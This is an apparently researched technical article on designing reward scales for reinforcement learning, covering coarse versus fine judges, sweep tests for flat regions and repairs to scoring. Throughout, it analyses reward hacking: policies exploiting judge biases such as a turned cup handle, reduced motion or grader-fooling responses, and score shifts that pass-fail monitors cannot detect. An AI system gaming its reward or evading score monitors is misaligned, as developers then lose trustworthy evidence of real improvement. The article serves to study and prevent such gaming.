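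Limits on perception do not divide a quantity such as distance into classes. Someone may be unable to tell a cup at 7 cm from one at 8 cm, or one at 8 cm from one at 9 cm, but can easily tell 7 cm from 15 cm. Any boundary between two classes would therefore separate some cups that look the same.

A continuous score with a known flaw can be better than a coarse one. Suppose a robot has to place a cup on a mark, and a judge scores the cup's true value exactly but adds 0.1 if the handle faces the camera. Turning the handle leaves the cup 1 cm off the mark, which lowers its true value to 0.95 but raises its score to 1.05. A cup exactly on the mark without the bonus scores 1.00, so the robot turns the handle. The true value of 0.95 is still higher than 0.875, the average for cups spread evenly over the top band of a judge that gives only three grades.

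In general, maximising a continuous score gives an outcome that falls short of the best one by at most the difference between the score's largest and smallest errors, which is 0.1 here. With the three-grade judge, the shortfall can be as large as the full width of the top band, 0.25. Coarse grades are worth considering for a continuous quantity when the errors that training can exploit are about as large as the bands.

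Rounding a flawed score doesn't fully remove the flaw either. If the same judge converted its scores into three grades, a cup at 6.5 cm with its handle turned would score 0.675 + 0.1 = 0.775 and get the top grade, which should end at 5 cm. Turning the handle would still raise the grade whenever the score was just below a grade boundary.

### Low scores for mediocre outcomes

Shang and colleagues make a different argument for a coarser reward, which holds even if the finer one is perfectly accurate. Partial credit can lead a policy to settle on mediocre outcomes. An all-or-nothing reward, which gives the same score to every outcome short of full success, can avoid this.

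Their analysis uses policy gradient with exact gradients, in which a more likely outcome gets a larger update, as in Sinha and colleagues' equations. If the outcomes have nothing in common, the logit of outcome y (the raw output behind its probability) changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

Suppose the best outcome has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.5%, a mediocre outcome has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 93.5%, and bad outcomes have a reward of −1 and a total probability of 6%. The average reward is 0.693. The best outcome is 0.307 above this average and the mediocre one only 0.107, but the mediocre outcome's logit grows 65 times faster because that outcome is so much more common.

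The policy then moves from bad outcomes to the mediocre one, and the best outcome becomes rarer. Once nearly every outcome is mediocre, the rewards hardly vary, so training almost stops. If the mediocre outcome scored −1 instead, its logit would fall from the start, and the best outcome's logit would initially grow 6.5 times faster than under the original reward.

Reward variance at the start of training does not predict this problem. In the example, the initial variance is 0.183 with partial credit and 0.020 without it, which suggests that partial credit is better for training. The problem appears later, when the policy has concentrated on the mediocre outcome and the variance has collapsed.

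Shang and colleagues prove that partial credit can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the best outcome is rare enough at the start. However, the full theorem makes the narrow assumption that bad outcomes have a starting probability of at most 10% and the best outcome less than 2%, so the policy must already produce the mediocre outcome at least 88% of the time. If p is the best outcome's starting probability, the time needed is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) with partial credit and at most proportional to 1/p without it. The ratio between these bounds grows only as the thirteenth root of 1/p, although the actual ratio may be larger.

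The outcomes also have to be unrelated. If changes that make the mediocre outcome more likely also make the best one more likely, partial credit need not cause a delay. Shang and colleagues find that when the two are extremely similar, the policy may even need partial credit to reach the best outcome. In many physical tasks, the outcomes are related. For example, the movement that leaves a cup 6 cm from its mark is close to the one that leaves it 1 cm away, so learning the first helps with learning the second. The argument against partial credit is stronger when the mediocre outcome requires a different strategy, such as pushing the cup with the arm instead of picking it up.

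Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, whereas the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. Exceptions included cases where partial credit taught both instructions quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

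These results complicate choosing a reward model by its ranking accuracy, because accuracy counts every misranked pair as equally harmful. Shang and colleagues therefore tried ignoring misranked pairs in which the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, since training would not reinforce that answer. Across 13 reward models, the adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains never reached 0.4.

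### Experiments with different grade scales

Three experiments that directly compared coarse and fine scales seem to disagree. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the finer scale usually worked better. They trained two small language models to answer medical and scientific questions. For each question, a judge scored the answer against a list of criteria, using either true-or-false marks or ratings from 0 to 10. The reward was a weighted total of these scores.

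Ratings led to better test results in 10 of 16 comparisons. They did better in 7 of 8 comparisons when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, but in only 3 of 8 when the judge was the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The average gains were small, about 0.011 and 0.004 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1.

Compared with true-or-false scoring, ratings reduced the rate of ties in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject, but they did not consistently make the judge more accurate. When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, its agreement with the majority view of three stronger models fell in all four settings, yet training on its ratings usually gave better results. The benefit probably came from fewer ties. But even the true-or-false version was not very coarse, because it added up scores on several criteria, and ten equally weighted criteria give eleven possible totals.

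Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got better results with a coarser rating scale in *CoRPO*. They trained a language model to rate two candidate answers to a problem, one correct and one incorrect, and rewarded it according to how much higher it rated the correct one. The model used either four ratings (−2, −1, 1 and 2) or whole numbers from 0 to 10. On the kind of problem used in training, it succeeded in 56% of attempts with four ratings and 37% with the longer scale. On other problems, it succeeded in 53% with four ratings and 50% with the longer scale.

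The short scale's advantage disappeared when the model had 16 attempts at each problem. The model succeeded at least once on 83% of the training-type problems with the short scale and 85% with the long one, and on 82% of the other problems with either scale. The short scale made the model more consistent without widening the range of problems it could solve. The experiment also provides little evidence about coarse judges, because the scale was part of the trained model's own output, so changing it changed the task as well as the reward.

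Garg and colleagues point out that graded rewards can also lead GRPO to reinforce a failure for being less bad than the others, because it compares each attempt with its group's average. In one of their examples, a wrong verdict had a reward of −1 in a group that averaged −1.125, which gave it a positive advantage of 0.125. In one batch from early in training, 18% of attempts were failures with a positive advantage.

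Their solution keeps the grades but compares each attempt's reward with the group's average or the minimum reward for a correct answer, whichever is higher. Here the minimum was 0, so the wrong verdict's advantage became −1. A designer can therefore stop training from reinforcing failures without giving them all the same score.

In the third experiment, Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters on physics problems to compare a right-or-wrong reward with one that added partial credit. The right-or-wrong reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and numerical answers counted as correct if they were within 1% of the reference. The finer reward added as much as 0.45 for giving a final answer in the required format, using recognisable units and writing valid fractions. It also subtracted 0.25 for some violations of conservation laws,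 and the total was capped at 1.

| Test | Right or wrong | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| PhyX (multiple choice) | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| PhysReason | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysOlym-A | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| PhysUniBench (open-ended) | 37.0% | 37.7% |

The two rewards gave almost the same results on multiple-choice questions, but the simple one did better on three of the four open-ended tests. The comparison used one training run for each reward. On PhysReason, the simple reward's results had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs, so the 8.9-point gap could be partly due to chance. The gaps on OlympiadBench-Physics and PhysOlym-A are about three to four times the corresponding standard deviations.

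Yang explains the result with a problem whose correct answer is 19.6 newtons. Every correct solution scored 1 under both rewards because of the upper limit. Under the finer reward, a well-formatted wrong answer of 42.0 scored 0.45, while a wrong answer of 19.8 with less elaborate working scored 0.25. The partial credit broke their tie in favour of the answer that was much further off. The finer reward ordered 14.3% of pairs within groups differently from the simple reward, and 87% of those changes were between two wrong answers. The experiment does not show how partial credit for numerical closeness would have performed.

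### Errors, starting policies and goals

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from how accurate the extra distinctions are. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the finer scale helped mainly with the stronger judge. Similarly, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that ten grades broke ties mostly correctly for Llama 70B but almost at random for InternLM2.5 20B.

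How much a finer scale helps depends on the size of the judge's errors relative to the width of the band it would divide. Two cups that land at random in the top band differ in true value by 0.083 on average. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, a continuous judge puts two cups with that difference in the right order 88% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it does so only 55% of the time.

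A finer reward scale can be harmful even when it ranks most pairs correctly, if its errors depend on a feature the policy can control, such as hedging or formatting. Every update then pushes the policy in the same direction, whereas random errors cancel out over many updates.

Whether a policy can learn from a coarse reward depends on how often it succeeds at the start. If it succeeds fully in 1 attempt in 1,000, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the policy learns nothing from those groups under an all-or-nothing reward. At a success rate of 5%, about a third of groups contain at least one success. Shang and colleagues cite evidence that when full success is very rare at first, starting with partial credit and later switching to an all-or-nothing reward works better than using an all-or-nothing reward from the beginning.

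Two of the experiments that favoured coarse scales avoided this problem by design. Yang removed about 22% of the prompts because the model always or never solved them, and Garg and colleagues discarded groups whose attempts all had the same reward. A coarse reward would probably have done less well if many prompts had been too hard for the model to ever solve.

The goals also differed. Yang's physics problems had one correct answer, and Garg and colleagues' model had to identify which of two answers was correct, so each response was either right or wrong. A medical answer can partly meet a criterion, and a rating from 0 to 10 can measure how fully it does. The three-grade judge's top grade is enough if the cup can be anywhere within 5 cm of the mark. If the cup has to be within 1 cm, that grade also covers failures, and only a finer measurement can distinguish them from successes.

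## How can a flat region be found and the missing distinction restored?

The most direct way to find a flat region is to vary one physical quantity, hold everything else constant, and plot the score. The plot also helps in choosing a repair. If the average score changes slightly across the flat region, the proxy contains some information about the quantity, and a repair can amplify it. If the score does not change at all, the information may be lost in the model's last step, or the model may never have encoded it.

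### The sweep test

Suppose a cup has to end up on its mark to within 1 cm. A tester fixes the camera, the lighting and the position of the robot arm, and then follows five steps:

1. Move the cup from 0 to 20 cm from the mark in steps smaller than the precision the task needs, and measure each distance with a ruler. Half-centimetre steps give 41 positions.
2. Collect several scores for each position, in random order. A model that writes out its ratings can score the same photograph again. CLIP always gives the same photograph the same score, so it needs a new photograph each time.
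3. Plot the average score and its spread against distance.
4. For each position, find the smallest change in distance that the proxy detects reliably. One possible standard is that the nearer cup scores higher at least 90% of the time.
5. Compare that change with the precision the task needs.

The sweep takes 410 scores, ten for each position. On the plot, a level stretch is a flat region, a stretch where the score rises with distance is a wrong slope, and a wide spread at a single position is noise.

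The three-grade cup judge's plot is flat except for steps at 5 cm and 15 cm. Only about a tenth of the possible 1 cm moves along the 20 cm cross one of these steps, so the judge is far too coarse for this task.

The smoother judge needs repeated scores, because its plot slopes everywhere but only very gently in the middle. If each of its scores has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, these are the smallest changes that meet the 90% standard:

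| Scores averaged for each cup | Smoother judge, steep bands | Smoother judge, starting at 10 cm | Three-grade judge, starting at 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 cm | 5.8 cm | 5 cm |
| 10 | 0.3 cm | 5.2 cm | 5 cm |
| 100 | 0.1 cm | 4.5 cm | 5 cm |
| 2,050 | 0.02 cm | 1 cm | 5 cm |

In the steep bands, a single score is precise enough for the task. In the middle, detecting a 1 cm change with the smoother judge would take about 2,050 scores of each cup, which is possible in principle but hardly practical.

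The tester should also measure a few hundred placements by the current policy and count how often the nearer of two cups scores higher. The robot may never produce some of the staged positions in the sweep, and it may produce scenes that the sweep left out, such as a cup lying on its side. The three-grade judge gives different scores to half of all pairs if the cups land evenly between 3 and 7 cm, but to none if they land between 6 and 14 cm.

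The count has to include pairs that are close together. When cups land evenly over the whole 20 cm, the judge separates 62.5% of all pairs but only about 10% of those that are 1 cm apart. The test also has to be repeated during training, because an improving policy can move its outcomes into a flat region. Luo and colleagues use a similar check in *CriticHack*, but it covers mistakes that people can name, such as opening the wrong drawer, instead of a continuous quantity.

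A physical sweep can be slow, but a simulator can produce one quickly. In *PhyCo*, Narayanan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made more than 100,000 simulated videos, systematically varying friction, bounciness, softness and applied force. They made the videos for training, but similar videos would also suit a sweep test.

### What scores alone cannot show

During training, developers often see only the scores. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, proves that some changes in a policy leave no trace in them. In Cole's model, a judge has a hidden score for each criterion and reports a pass if that score is above a pass mark. Now suppose that every hidden score moves away from the pass mark in proportion:

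new score = pass mark + D × (old score − pass mark), where D is positive.

Each score stays on the same side of the mark, so no verdict changes. With D = 1.5, the failures become worse and the passes better, but someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell.

A third grade adds a second cut-off, and the stretch pushes some scores across it. Suppose the hidden scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The pass mark is 0.5, and answers between 0.3 and 0.5 partly meet the criterion:

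| | Not met | Partly met | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stretch | 6.7% | 24.2% | 69.1% |
| After a stretch with D = 1.5 | 12.2% | 18.7% | 69.1% |

The pass rate is unchanged, but the share of complete failures has nearly doubled. If the scores follow a bell curve before and after, and the cut-offs stay fixed, the shares of the three grades determine the mean and standard deviation, so every stretch changes the shares. Cole calls this a Gaussian model, after the mathematical name for the bell curve.

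To measure the effect in practice, Cole used the language model Qwen3.5-27B to grade a smaller model's answers to questions from MATH and SciBench, two benchmarks of mathematics and science. Qwen scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on seven criteria. Cole fitted the Gaussian model to 8,192 early answers from each benchmark, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which made 14 constructed tests.

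Pass-or-fail verdicts revealed none of the 14 stretches, as the proof guarantees, but three grades revealed all of them. For each stretch, the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of results under the original and stretched distributions was between 0.02 and 0.11. With 1,024 samples and a 5% rate of false alarms, a statistical test detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time. These detection rates are upper limits, because the test used the exact distributions, which a real monitor would have to estimate.

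The cut-offs also have to stay fixed, but in Cole's experiments they drifted. On MATH, the drift the model did not account for was about eight times what sampling noise would produce. A drifting cut-off can look like a stretch, so a developer who relies on the middle grade has to check the judge from time to time.

Adding a third grade separates some outcomes that two grades score the same, but not all of them. When a robot's cups move from 6 cm to 14 cm, the three-grade cup judge still gives them all 0.5. More grades would detect that change, but any scale with a finite number of grades will miss some changes within a grade.

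There is also a shift that no finer scale reveals. Cole assumes that ordinary improvement raises a factor f that all the criteria share. The hidden score on each criterion is

w × f + error,

where w measures how strongly the criterion depends on the shared factor. If f rises by 1, each score rises by its own w. A confident writing style that happened to raise each score by exactly w would produce the same scores without any improvement in the answers. Cole constructed two policies whose predicted accuracy differed by 18.25 percentage points but whose grades on all seven criteria had the same joint distribution. Even continuous scores could not have distinguished them.

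Such an exact match may be rare. Four searches through the model's actual answers found no natural example, and ten training runs that rewarded presentation and penalised sound reasoning detectably changed the grades. The assumption of a shared factor is also only approximate. It predicted grade changes on MATH and SciBench much better than assuming no change, but on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, it did worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that training on varied medical tasks changes the criteria separately.

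A ruler avoids the problem because its evidence does not come from the judge. For language tasks, Cole recommends answers with known grades that are kept out of training, an independent judge, or reading the responses.

### Getting more from the same model

Some repairs recover information that the model or its scores already contain. The simplest is to average over the judge's grade probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every grade before it writes one down, and the written grade is usually the likeliest. The average uses the others too:

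score = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + pₖgₖ,

where pᵢ is the probability of grade gᵢ. Suppose the cup judge has these probabilities:

| Distance | Grade 1 | Grade 0.5 | Grade 0 | Written grade | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 10 cm | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 14 cm | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The written grades are tied, but the averages rank the cups correctly. Computing the averages takes almost no extra work if the developer has access to the probabilities. Otherwise, the developer can estimate them by sampling many answers.

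Averaging fails when the judge assigns almost all the probability to one grade. If it assigned a 99% probability to 0.5 at all three distances, the averages could differ by at most 0.01. This is probably why averaging did not help with the slant estimates in *Anchored, Not Graded*.

A model can also learn to use its probabilities as a finer scale. Robometer, the reward model by Liang and colleagues, divides progress through a task into ten bins and reports the average of the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities. Its training targets split each value between the two nearest bins, so the average can take any value between the centres. For example, progress of 0.62 becomes 30% in the bin centred on 0.55 and 70% in the bin centred on 0.65. An ordinary judge has had no such training, and its probabilities may reflect how often people use each number more than how far the cup is from the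 mark.

Another repair is to replace one broad question with several narrow ones. A judge could answer whether the cup is within 2 cm, within 4 cm and so on up to 18 cm. Counting the yes answers divides the 20 cm into ten bands instead of three, and if every answer were correct, the share of tied pairs would fall from 37.5% to 10%. This takes nine answers for each cup, and it adds noise if the judge cannot distinguish 8 cm from 10 cm.

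Narayanan and colleagues used questions of this kind to train a video generator. The generator takes an image, a text prompt and a map that sets physical properties such as friction for different parts of the scene. A vision-language model then answers yes-or-no questions about the resulting video, such as whether the friction lies between two given values, with several ranges for each property. The training loss is

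−Σ log σ(z₊ − z₋),

where σ is the sigmoid function, and z₊ and z₋ are the model's raw outputs for the right and wrong answers to a question. The loss depends on how strongly the model favours the right answer, so it can distinguish two videos that both get a "yes". However, it levels off once the model is sure, which is a reason to use several ranges with different edges.

To check the direction of a force, researchers drew a blue sector on the video and had the model judge whether the object moved within it. The model only has to compare the movement with a visible boundary instead of estimating an angle. A ring drawn around a cup's mark could help in the same way.

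The questions are useful only if the model can answer them, so Narayanan and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, on their simulated videos. It answered 84.8% of the yes-or-no questions correctly on 100 videos it had not seen in training. When it instead estimated the properties as numbers from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.14.

Training with this reward brought the generated videos closer to the requested properties:

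| Property | Error without the reward | Error with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the force | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Friction | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Direction of the force | 38.1° | 22.5° |
| Bounciness | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Softness | 0.14 | 0.10 |

A fine-tuned model of the same kind as the one that provided the reward measured these errors, so the generator may partly have learned to score well on that model. Physics-IQ, which compares generated videos with recordings of real events, is a more independent check. The Physics-IQ score rose from 35.3 to 36.3 for full-length videos, and from 38.9 to 43.6 when the generator made shorter videos and repeated the last frame. None of these comparisons tests several questions against a single one. The reward also takes a lot of compute, about 70 minutes on eight high-end processors for each property, because the training signal has to pass back through both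 the vision-language model and the generator.

A third repair changes only the arithmetic of the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with a reward that adds up scores on several criteria. Some of these scores fall within a narrow range. For example, when a program measures how closely a copied text matches the original, a copy with one mistake and a copy with ten can both score above 0.9.

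Yu and colleagues therefore spread out each criterion's scores within a group of answers to the same prompt:

new score = L + (U − L) × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

L is 0 if the lowest score is below a pass threshold, and 0.5 otherwise. U is 1 if the highest score is above the threshold, and 0.5 otherwise. A group in which every answer fails therefore stays in the lower half of the scale. With a threshold of 0.5, three copies that score 0.995, 0.98 and 0.95 get new scores of 1, 0.83 and 0.5.

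Rescaling the scores would make no difference to GRPO if the reward had a single criterion, because GRPO already rescales scores within each group. It matters when the reward combines several criteria, because a criterion whose scores range from 0.95 to 0.995 has almost no influence next to one whose scores range from 0 to 1. GRPO normalises only the total, so it does not correct this imbalance.

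Spreading takes almost no computing time, but it has the same weaknesses with exact ties and noise as GRPO's own rescaling. It suits the text comparison because a program that counts mistakes makes no random errors, but it would work much less well with a noisy judge.

The method raised the average score on 15 tests compared with a reward that checked only the final answer. With three sets of training data, the score rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The method also added detailed criteria and changed how the reward combines them, so these gains do not show how much the spreading contributed.

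### Training on the missing distinction

If a distinction is visible in the images but missing from the scores, more training can help, as fine-tuning on labelled images did with the slant estimates. But most robot tasks have no such labels, particularly for failed attempts. A frame halfway through a successful demonstration can count as 50% progress, but it is much less clear how much progress a robot has made when it drops the cup halfway.

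Liang and colleagues addressed this by adding comparisons to Robometer's training. The model watches two videos and predicts which one completes the task better. The comparisons need no human scores, because the researchers constructed them in three ways:

- They paired a successful attempt with a failed or less complete attempt at the same task.
- They paired a video that matches the instruction with one that shows a different task.
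- They took a successful video and played part of it backwards, so that the robot appeared to undo its progress.

Training on comparisons does not change how people use the reward afterwards. Robometer can still watch a single video and return its progress. To find out what the comparisons contributed, Liang and colleagues trained three versions and tested them on newly recorded attempts in scenes that were not in the training data. Both correlations below run from −1 to 1:

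| Training | Correlation between score and time in successful videos | Rank correlation between final scores and quality of attempts | Average gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The version trained only on progress labels gave steadily rising scores during successful attempts, but its final scores for successes and failures were nearly the same. A plot of only successful attempts would therefore not have shown the problem. Adding comparisons tripled the gap between those final scores, and then adding failed attempts widened it further.

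Training with Robometer also raised a real robot's success at putting a bowl on a table from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for training with RoboReward. The two reward models differ in several ways, including their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the finer scale.

A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the distinctions that appear in its training pairs, which may be why Robometer still barely separated the right drawer from the wrong one in *CriticHack*.

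Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on more than a million videos, but fine-tuning it on about 11,000 robot successes and failures was enough to raise its rank correlation on that collection from 0.44 to 0.80. Qwen3-VL, the general model they built it from, reached only 0.10 after the same fine-tuning.

It is also possible to learn what a good movement looks like from successful attempts alone. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, trained a model to predict how a scene should change over the next few moments if the robot is succeeding. The reward compares this prediction with the actual change:

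reward = c × m − 0.3 × (1 − m).

Here c is 1 if the actual change is in the predicted direction and −1 if it is in the opposite direction, and m is 1 if the two changes are equally large. A movement in the right direction at half the expected size gives an m of 0.5 and earns 0.35. If the robot stops moving, m is near zero and the reward is about −0.3, whereas a reward based on progress would stay constant. The method cannot help if the model's internal representation of the scene does not capture the movement.

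### Measuring the quantity directly

A designer can add a measurement the judge lacks instead of improving the judge. For the cup, this could be a calibrated camera that measures d directly. Measuring how a person moves in a video is harder, because the video contains no joint angles or forces.

*PHYMOTION* (2026) presents a reward that reconstructs these quantities. Software estimates a three-dimensional body from the video, transfers its motion to a human model in a physics simulator, and calculates the forces needed to reproduce it. The reward is the average of three scores:

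- One score covers the joints, with deductions for excessive speed, impossible angles and body parts that pass through each other.
- Another covers contact with the ground, with deductions for sliding, sinking or floating feet and for loss of balance.
- The last covers forces, with deductions for implausible joint torques, ground forces and effort.

Six people compared 1,200 pairs of generated videos. Excluding ties, the new scores agreed with their judgements about 80% of the time, compared with 50% to 66% for most existing measures. The new scores had a rank correlation of 0.376 with human judgements, compared with 0.262 for the best existing measure. This is a clear improvement, but much of what people notice is still missing from the reward.

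Training with the reward also raised the Elo rating of a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters from 1,553 to 1,621, above the 1,604 of a generator with 14 billion parameters. These ratings are calculated from people's choices between pairs of videos. The measurement takes 2.8 seconds per video, compared with 0.2 to 0.25 seconds for two learned rewards, but it added only 7% to training time because it ran alongside other work.

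As a possible side effect of training, a measure of movement in the videos fell by 35% for one generator and 55% for another. Some of the lost movement may have been flicker and other faults. But a body that moves less has fewer chances to slide, lose its balance or use implausible force, so the generator can raise its reward by reducing movement. People rated 8% of the videos as too slow after training, up from 3%, so the visible effect was modest.

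The reward in *PHYMOTION* also has flat regions. Several of its terms count a fault only beyond a tolerance, so two joint speeds within the tolerance get the same score on that term. This is reasonable if people don't care about the difference, but a designer who wanted the smoothest possible motion would also have to measure jerk.

A simulator already provides exact positions, so the remaining problem is to turn a goal into a score. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) did this for a simulated pool table. The system first learned small programs that detect events such as a ball hitting another ball or rebounding from a cushion. A language model then combined these events into a reward program for a goal written in ordinary language.

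One program is for potting the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a cushion. It has five conditions: the cue ball curves around the black ball, the cue ball then hits the 9-ball, nothing rebounds from a cushion, the 9-ball goes into the correct pocket, and the cue ball stops near a chosen point. The reward is the average of the five condition scores. A shot that meets every condition except potting the ball scores 0.8, whereas a reward for success alone would give it 0, the same as a complete miss.

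Memery and Subr compared the two kinds of reward on 100 table layouts and 10 goals. They searched for shots with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end. Hand-written code then checked whether the chosen shot achieved the goal. Partial credit led to more successes at every search budget, from 50 to 1,000 tries.

Binary success makes almost the entire space of shots flat, so a search gets no signal when a shot is close to succeeding. Partial credit provides that signal by raising the score for each condition a shot meets. It is also safer here than in some of the training experiments in the previous section, because the search keeps the best shot it has found, and a shot that meets every condition outscores all the others. A policy trained gradually on the same reward could get stuck on shots that earn only partial credit. For example,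 a very soft shot that touches nothing earns 0.2 because it meets the condition that nothing rebounds from a cushion.

The event detectors can also introduce flat regions. Many early versions required the cue ball to exceed a fixed speed, but the threshold was wrong, so they gave nearly the same output for every shot. Memery and Subr reduced this problem by preferring detectors whose outputs differed more when the balls' paths differed more, a check similar to the sweep test but automatic. Some detectors with bad thresholds remained. The detectors also work only in the environment where the system learned them, and the method needs the simulator's record of every position, which a camera on a real table does not provide.

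### New errors in a finer score

Every repair that makes a score finer can also give an optimiser more error to exploit. Suppose turning the cup's handle towards the camera makes a judge slightly more likely to choose a high grade. With written grades, a cup at 10 cm still gets 0.5. If the designer switches to averaging over grade probabilities, turning the handle raises the score, and the robot may learn to do that instead of moving the cup closer.

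A second sweep can check whether the repaired score responds to things that should not matter. The tester leaves the cup at 10 cm and varies the direction of its handle, the lighting and the colour of the table. If turning the handle changes the repaired score by more than moving the cup 1 cm does, the score is not yet safe to optimise. The designer can remove the cause, for example by resetting irrelevant objects before scoring, as Luo and colleagues did with their re-rendered reward. The designer can instead merge nearby scores, but this also removes some real differences.

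An ordinary accuracy test may not show the danger. Yu and colleagues compared two ways of grading criteria that have a checkable answer. In one, a language model did all the grading. In the other, the model only extracted the answer, and a program checked it against the correct one. Accuracy on ordinary responses was 95.3% with the first method and 95.0% with the second.

The difference appeared on 1,000 responses that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. When a response discussed the problem but never gave a final answer, the model wrongly gave credit 15.1% of the time on its own and 11.5% of the time with the program. For responses designed to fool the grader, the figures were 21.2% and 18.0%. Such responses may be rare before training, but a policy that earns credit for them will produce more of them.
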